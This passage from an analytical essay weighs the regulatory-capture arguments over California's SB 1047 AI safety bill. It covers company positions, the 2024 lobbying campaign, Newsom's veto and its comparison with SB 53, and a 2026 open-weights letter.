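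That is good evidence of what investors' representatives wanted, but poor evidence that the bill would have reduced investment. The August letter cited more than 4,200 AI startups in California that had raised money since 2020, which shows how much was at stake but not how much the bill would have put at risk. Its central warning about innovation, the state's economy and American leadership also appears almost word for word in R Street's coalition letter, so the two are not independent judgements. Investors could still have had good reason to be cautious about a startup years away from the threshold, since their investment would pay off only if the company grew. Nobody measured how many investors thought this way, and because Newsom vetoed the bill, its effect on investment could not be observed.

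## Regulatory capture, the industry campaign and the veto

Many opponents of SB 1047 thought it would help the largest AI companies, and some thought that was its purpose. They called this regulatory capture, meaning that firms shape their own rules to keep out competitors. The charge combines a claim about motive, that large AI companies wanted such rules in order to block rivals, with a claim about effect, that the rules would favour large companies whatever anyone intended. The evidence from 2024 is very different for the two claims.

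### The case that Gurley and Andreessen Horowitz made

The charge of regulatory capture predated SB 1047. *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* (Mollman, 2023) describes a talk on the subject that Gurley, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, gave at a technology conference in Los Angeles in September 2023. Gurley drew on the economist George Stigler, who held that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and runs it for its own benefit. His main example was Tropos Networks, a company he had invested in, which made wireless equipment that would have let cities offer free wi-fi downtown. According to Gurley, Verizon and Comcast used lobbyists to push bills through the Pennsylvania legislature that protected them from companies like Tropos, and similar rules then spread to other states.

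Gurley then turned to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had asked the Senate for AI regulation that May. Gurley said the leading AI companies were spreading "a negative open-source message" in Washington because open models were their biggest threat. His evidence here was weaker than in the wi-fi story, where the incumbents had backed specific bills against one kind of rival. For AI, he had only a general request for regulation and a guess about the motive.

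Andreessen Horowitz went further in a Wall Street Journal op-ed in the spring of 2024, writing that the "true purpose" of AI regulation was to suppress open-source work and deter startups. The firm was responding to a new federal advisory board on AI safety, which had 22 members and nobody from a startup. It recalled that Microsoft had once questioned the security of Linux, the free operating system that competed with Windows.

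The op-ed also argued that a large company might praise open models in public because it could use what the open-source community produced, knowing that the rules would start to apply once an open model became a real competitor. That is possible, but the claim about motive is then very hard to test, because a company's hostility to open models and its support for them both count as evidence of the same plan.

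Investors had motives too. As Mollman pointed out, venture capitalists gain if the startups they back can challenge the leading companies, and Andreessen Horowitz had stakes in nearly 100 AI developers.

### Which side the companies took

Most of the large AI companies opposed SB 1047, though they should have supported it if they wanted a barrier against rivals. OpenAI urged Newsom not to sign the bill, according to Brice (2024) in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. Google also opposed it, as Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* reported, and so did Meta. In its August letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that "nearly every major developer and investor" had concerns about the bill, but also warned that it would handicap entrepreneurs "to the benefit of big tech". Both statements could be true, but the big companies evidently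 did not expect to benefit.

Believers in regulatory capture could argue that OpenAI may have been holding out for a federal law that it could shape more easily, since its main objection was that Washington, not California, should regulate the most advanced models. Altman had told Congress that he didn't want to slow down startups or open-source projects but that they would still have to "comply with things". The fight over SB 1047 can't rule this out, but a plan to capture a federal law is no reason to think that OpenAI had captured SB 1047. OpenAI was also less opposed to state laws than its letter implied, since it supported AB 3211, another California bill that summer, which would have required labels on AI-generated content.

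Anthropic is the best candidate for regulatory capture, but its lobbying was a poor way to keep competitors out. It mostly asked for lighter duties and especially for limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, and a lighter law is easier for rivals to comply with. It got many of the changes it asked for, then told Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain and did not formally endorse the bill.

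Elon Musk, whose company xAI was then about a year old, backed the bill in late August (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*), though he called it a "tough call". Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz suggested on X that Musk had left California and then backed a law that would hurt it, but xAI was still in the state. Musk had also been warning about AI for years, so his support is not much evidence of a commercial plot.

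All this weakens the claim about motive, at least for SB 1047. It does less to weaken the claim about effect, because a company can oppose a law that hurts its rivals even more. If compliance cost every covered company $5 million a year, that would be 0.25 percent of a $2 billion training budget and 5 percent of a $100 million one. Both companies would lose money and might well oppose the law, even though it would put the smaller spender at a greater disadvantage.

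The thresholds are a bigger problem for the claim about the bill's effect. Companies below them would have had no compliance costs, so the bill would have given most startups a slight advantage over the giants. The relative burden would have been heaviest for a company that had just crossed the thresholds, which is roughly where the op-ed expected the rules to apply, but in 2024 any such company would have been very well funded. The ban on risky releases could also have been harder on open models, so the companies most likely to lose out included Meta, itself a large company.

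Opponents kept making the charge after the companies had taken sides. Shivani Mitra of Nous Research, a startup that works on open models, called the bill "an attempt at regulatory capture by powerful monopolies" in a comment on *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, the September petition to Newsom. The signatories included employees of Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, though they signed as individuals. Nikolas Ciminelli, an investor at Samsung Next, argued in his comment that regulation inspired by fear ends up concentrating power. His argument is more defensible because it doesn't require a conspiracy and could be true even of a law that every large company opposed.

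### The campaign from April to September 2024

Wiener published an outline of the bill in September 2023. In his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, he said that Y Combinator was among the first organisations he asked for comments. The public fight began in late April 2024. Between 28 April and 5 May, at least 35 people criticised the bill on X. The most common complaint was that the bill would hurt open source and small developers or help big companies capture the market. Others predicted that companies would leave California, or said that the drafters misunderstood how AI research works. Midha, the Andreessen Horowitz partner, was one of the 35. Doshi was not, but the count came from a search for the bill's number, which could easily have missed a post that didn't use it.

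Y Combinator's letter followed in June. It is unclear whether Doshi signed it. The founders made a milder version of the competition argument, warning of unintended harm. They feared the bill could "inadvertently" harm the state's technology economy and "undermine competition", ITPro reported. They also warned that courts might apply it to Google's search algorithm or to the software that recommends posts on social media. Wiener replied that the compute and cost thresholds made this very unlikely. A law that covered Google's search engine would also have been unlikely to protect Google.

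Wiener complained that neither Y Combinator nor Andreessen Horowitz had sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill. By then the two firms had published letters, podcasts, social media posts and a website against it. Andreessen Horowitz's August letter was fourteen pages long, but it mostly argued against the bill and contained few suggestions for new wording.

On 15 August, two weeks before the Assembly voted, eight of California's House Democrats asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Zoe Lofgren led the group, which also included Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. According to Roll Call, they wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill concentrated on extreme scenarios while largely ignoring harms such as disinformation and fake sexual images. The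 bill did ignore those harms, but on purpose, and other bills that year dealt with some of them. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed the bill.

The September petition asked for AI laws "grounded in evidence" and said that SB 1047 would stifle open-source development. Jeffrey Quesnelle, a founder of Nous Research, wrote in his comment that the company had begun moving its corporate offices out of California because of the bill. His comment was more specific than most warnings about an exodus, but it was only one company's account.

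Supporters campaigned as well. More than a hundred Hollywood figures endorsed the bill in September, and a YouGov poll found that nearly 80 percent of voters nationally supported it, according to Brice. Poll results on an obscure bill depend heavily on the wording, and opponents had published a poll that described the bill in very unflattering terms. Both sides then agreed on neutral wording for another poll, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62 percent to 25.

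### Newsom's reasons

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) objected above all to how the bill decided which models to cover. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so.

Newsom's objection was almost the reverse of what most opponents had argued. Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz also disliked the thresholds, but they feared that the law would cover too many companies. Taken literally, his objection implies that the law should cover more of them, including startups. He may have meant only that size is a poor measure of danger. That is reasonable, but if the state stops using size, it needs another way to decide whom to regulate, and he didn't offer one for small models.

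He also wrote that the bill ignored whether people deployed a system in a high-risk setting, let it make critical decisions or gave it sensitive data, and that it would hold a large model to strict standards even when it did something basic. This was close to the opponents' view. John Twigg, for example, had asked him in the petition to regulate applications such as fraud and bioterrorism, not the tools. Rules about use work well for a hospital or a bank, which can be inspected and fined. They do much less in the kind of case SB 1047 was for, such as a terrorist who downloads a model, because he is already breaking the law.

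In his third objection, Newsom called for a framework based on "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, by which he presumably meant evidence about how their abilities were developing, and for rules that could keep pace. The House Democrats and the petition had said much the same. He pointed to work already under way, including guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute and his own administration's study of threats to infrastructure. The bill had some flexibility, since a state agency could have changed the compute threshold starting in 2027, but Newsom did not mention this in his veto message.

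Newsom sided with Wiener on two points. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. With the second point, he rejected OpenAI's main argument. He mentioned innovation and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he did not mention startups, open-weight models or regulatory capture, which had taken up much of the campaign.

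### The supporters' response and the role of lobbying

Senator Scott Wiener said Newsom was criticizing the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, he called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, and said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to amend it. His strongest point was that the veto left companies building extremely powerful AI with no binding restrictions from American policymakers, only their own promises.

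The blogger thezvi went through Newsom's veto message line by line in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, and replied that the bill's safeguards mostly amounted to having a safety policy, publishing it and following it. That understates the bill, which would also have banned releases that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Some supporters blamed the veto on lobbying. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, said it showed the "enduring power and influence" of a rich industry. She came close to making her own accusation of regulatory capture, in which companies used their influence to prevent a rule instead of writing one.

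There is circumstantial evidence of regulatory capture. Brice described an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry. Ron Conway, an investor who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021, reportedly lobbied against the bill. Newsom also announced that Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had opposed the bill, would help lead work on new safeguards. Her startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million, partly from Andreessen Horowitz. None of this shows whether anything changed Newsom's mind. He had political reasons to listen to these people and may also have agreed with them. He signed 17 other AI bills that season, so he was not simply refusing to regulate the industry.

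### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Newsom's working group, which included Li, published recommendations that mostly resembled the policies he had vetoed, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The main thing missing was a serious discussion of legal liability. Wiener used the recommendations in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares the final SB 1047 with SB 53 as it stood in early September 2025.

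| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Money threshold | $100 million in training compute | $500 million in annual revenue for large developers |
| Safety policy | Write it, publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Risky releases | Banned if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No such ban |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
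| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Public computing cluster (CalCompute) | Planned | Planned |

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in late August. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The higher threshold largely addressed the complaint about startups, because a young company could train a very large model and still fall below it.

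Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 also tests the reasons he gave for his veto. Like SB 1047, the new law didn't cover small models or distinguish between risky and basic uses, so those two objections can't have been decisive for him, at least by 2025. His decision fits his objection about evidence, because the working group had given him the study he wanted. It also fits the supporters' suspicions, because the new bill was much less burdensome for large companies, but it doesn't show which mattered more.

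Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* noted that Anthropic supported SB 53 on the ground that it would formalise what Anthropic and other companies already did. A theory of capture would predict a law that turns the leading companies' habits into requirements, but SB 53 would have been a poor barrier to their smaller competitors because it exempted most of them.

OpenAI was less keen, and in August 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That month Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, both backed Leading the Future, a new political fund that Transformer described as a campaign against AI regulation. Two years earlier Marc Andreessen, of Andreessen Horowitz, had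 warned that AI executives wanted a government-approved "cartel" to protect them from startups, and Brockman may have been one of the executives he meant.

### The open-weights letter of July 2026

By 2026 a much larger coalition was arguing for open models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter asking American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Several of them had fought SB 1047, including Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Meta and Mozilla. Microsoft also signed, although the 2024 op-ed had used it as the classic example of a company that attacked open source to protect itself. Playground did not sign, but a new team was running the company by then, so its absence is not evidence of Doshi's views.

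The signatories kept the capture argument's claim that relying on a few closed models would weaken competition and leave critical technology "in the hands of a few providers", but they did not accuse anyone of seeking regulation for that purpose. They also conceded more than many opponents had in 2024, writing that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because developers lose control of a released model and modified versions are hard to trace. They answered that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find flaws in open models. This argument is more convincing for software, which defenders can patch, than for biological weapons, which the letter does not discuss.

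OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign the open letter at first, according to Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026). This seemed to divide companies that sold closed models from the rest of the industry, but OpenAI signed within hours. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) listed it among 32 signatories. Two days after publication there were 50, including Google, according to IT之家's *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026). Anthropic and its largest investor, Amazon, had still not signed.

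OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing, because the letter did not commit anyone to publishing a model's weights. Andreessen Horowitz had predicted in 2024 that large companies would praise openness while counting on regulation to contain it. But the signers asked for less regulation of open models, which is a strange request from a company that is counting on more. Musk said he fully supported the letter, 杨 reported in *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*. He had also supported SB 1047, which is consistent, since someone can want safety tests for the largest models and still want companies to release the ones that pass.
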